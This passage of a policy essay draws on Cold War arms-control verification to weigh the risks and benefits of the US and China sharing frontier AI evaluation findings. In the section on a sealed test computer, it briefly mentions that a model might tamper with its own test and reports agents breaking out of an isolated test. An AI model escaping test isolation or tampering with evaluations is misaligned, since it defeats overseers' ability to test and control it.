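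The Americans could share all this and still keep the exact values of A and B secret. Neither side had to explain how its bombs worked, although people with a cable that close to a bomb might learn more than its yield. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive, but the Americans were promoting the method at the time. The rules the two sides agreed in 1990 allowed devices to stop the measuring equipment from picking up details of a bomb's design.

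A model's score depends partly on how the tester elicits its capabilities, a problem much like the bias in the seismic formula. British, American and Chinese evaluators could check for this by testing the same open-weight model and comparing scores. They would reveal something about their own skill, but nothing about any unreleased model.

The exchange of missile-test telemetry was much broader. Telemetry is the stream of measurements, such as acceleration and the separation of stages, that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The START treaty of 1991 banned most encryption of these signals and required each side to hand over recordings after a test, with the information needed to interpret them. This helped each side check the other's compliance with limits on how many warheads a missile could carry and how much weight it could lift. Telemetry describes how a missile flies,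 so the designs of the warheads stayed secret, but each side still gave up a great deal of raw data. The exchange was easier to accept because each side had been intercepting the other's signals for decades. A government asked to share scores for a model its rival can already test is in a similar position.

The New START treaty of 2010 reduced the exchange. Each side shared data on the same number of missile flights, at most five a year, and chose which of its own flights to include. Russian negotiators had objected to sharing more, partly because Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so the United States would have learned more from an equal exchange.

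Rivals have exchanged narrow technical information without revealing related secrets, but these examples are cases where they reached an agreement. When they could find no safe form of exchange, they usually exchanged nothing, and those failures are less well known.

### When openness makes an attack easier

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states don't save money by agreeing to limit their weapons and letting each other check. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state often can't safely admit enough inspectors to remove its rival's fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for the lack of agreements. Inspectors who see enough to be sure the state is complying may also see enough to help their own government attack it.

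In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if

```
[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k
```

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is the gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so monitoring must catch at least 44% of attempts.

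Security sets an upper limit on τ. More thorough inspections teach the monitoring state more that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point comes at 60%, the two states can agree on any level of inspection between 44% and 60%, but if it comes at 30%, no level is acceptable to both. Coe and Vaynman find that without the upper limit, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

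The trade-off is severe when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as its weapons. Coe and Vaynman call these "colocated" secrets. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but they could also have learned how his guards protected him. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspections to contact plotters. Hussein obstructed the inspectors even after he had abandoned the weapons, and American officials took this as a sign that he still had some.

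A state may also want to hide how little it has. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen. A government whose evaluators were well behind those of other states might be reluctant to share findings for the same reason.

Negotiators sometimes found a way round the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. Both sides later accepted closer monitoring at a single missile factory. The Americans could use a sensor there that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. This helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles.

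### How AI findings differ from weapons sites

The exchange that Washington and Beijing might hold would set no limits on either side, so neither would need to catch the other cheating. The level of transparency, τ in Coe and Vaynman's model, would therefore have no minimum. The two governments could gain something from exchanging a single yes or no each year, while an arms treaty with such weak monitoring would collapse. Transparency would still have a maximum, because a rival could use a detailed finding in an attack.

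A written finding is also easier to censor than a factory visit, where an inspector may notice what is on the next bench. An official can delete sensitive sentences from a report, but this helps less when the secret is part of the score itself. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Arms control failed for almost every widely used technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including drones and cyber weapons. Frontier AI seems to be an extreme case on both measures. A model's hacking score also indicates its commercial abilities, and an editor can't remove that information from the score.

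During the Cold War, the United States thought its open society put it at a disadvantage against the secretive Soviet Union, so it pressed for inspections, which Moscow resisted. These roles are partly reversed in AI, because many of the leading Chinese models are open. American officials may have more secrets about models to protect than their Chinese counterparts, although the Chinese government remains much more secretive about its intentions.

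Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will already have revealed any information it benefits from disclosing. If developers and governments behave this way, they have already published most of the results that impress customers or deter enemies. The findings left for officials to share would then be more sensitive than those in a typical system card, and a government that judged the risk of an exchange from the public record would underestimate it.

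One possible solution is to use a machine that controls what is revealed. In the early 1990s the American laboratory at Brookhaven built a prototype computer called CIVET for measuring sensitive objects. As Vanier, Sviridov and Seldiakov describe it, the designers meant it to process classified data securely and display only a non-sensitive result. They kept the hardware and software simple so that others could check them, and Russian experts later studied the design. An equivalent for AI would be a sealed computer that runs an agreed test on an unreleased model and displays only "pass" or "fail". It would be harder to build because a model, unlike a warhead, might tamper with the computer testing it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test. A sealed test would also have no human tester who could notice that the model had cheated or that the elicitation was poor.

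Alternatively, both governments could give a third party access to their models and let it report only whether each had crossed a threshold. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies, which the United Nations inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do. Beijing would probably not accept UK AISI as the monitor. A body from a country close to neither side might be more acceptable, but it would need the skill to test frontier models and would immediately become a target for both countries' intelligence services.

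### What the sender gets in return

A government that shares findings may receive some too. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made a similar argument for talks in general in July 2026. She told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that dialogue let Americans see where Chinese AI was going and what had succeeded or failed. Without it, Chow reports, they would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read Chow's report too, and it would give them a good reason to say less.

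Chinese findings would be most valuable to Washington if they concerned unreleased models. They might also be useful for what they showed about the evaluators. If CAISI measured a score of 40% for an open model and a Chinese laboratory measured 55% for the same model on the same test, CAISI would have reason to suspect that it had been underestimating Chinese models in general. Bucknall and colleagues point out that international cooperation is especially useful for testing models in several languages. Chinese evaluators are well placed to find out what an American developer would want to know about whether its model's safeguards fail in Mandarin or Cantonese.

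The sender can also benefit from what the recipient learns, because it may prevent a misreading. The suspicion about Soviet nuclear tests is an example. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few tests still seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit even after correcting for the best estimate of the bias, but all were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying. By sharing the yields of past tests and samples of its rock, the Soviet Union gave the Americans a better basis for judging its compliance. The evidence didn't settle the political argument. Van der Vink and Paine think American opponents of further limits on testing had exaggerated the technical uncertainty. Officials who dislike any dealings with a rival may similarly exaggerate the danger of sharing AI findings.

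Sharing a reassuring AI evaluation result could prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 85% chance that an American model can disable its air defences, and will disconnect part of the network, at great expense, if its estimate is above 80%. If the model can't do it and American officials share a negative result that is right nine times in ten, the rival's estimate should fall to about 39%. The rival would then keep its air defences connected, and American officials would not have to work out why it had suddenly changed its military posture. Any such result is less useful to a recipient that doubts the sender's honesty.

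Part of this benefit may be available without sharing any findings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks they could set these up without first trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they shared vulnerabilities. American leaders used the Washington–Moscow hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. But after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.
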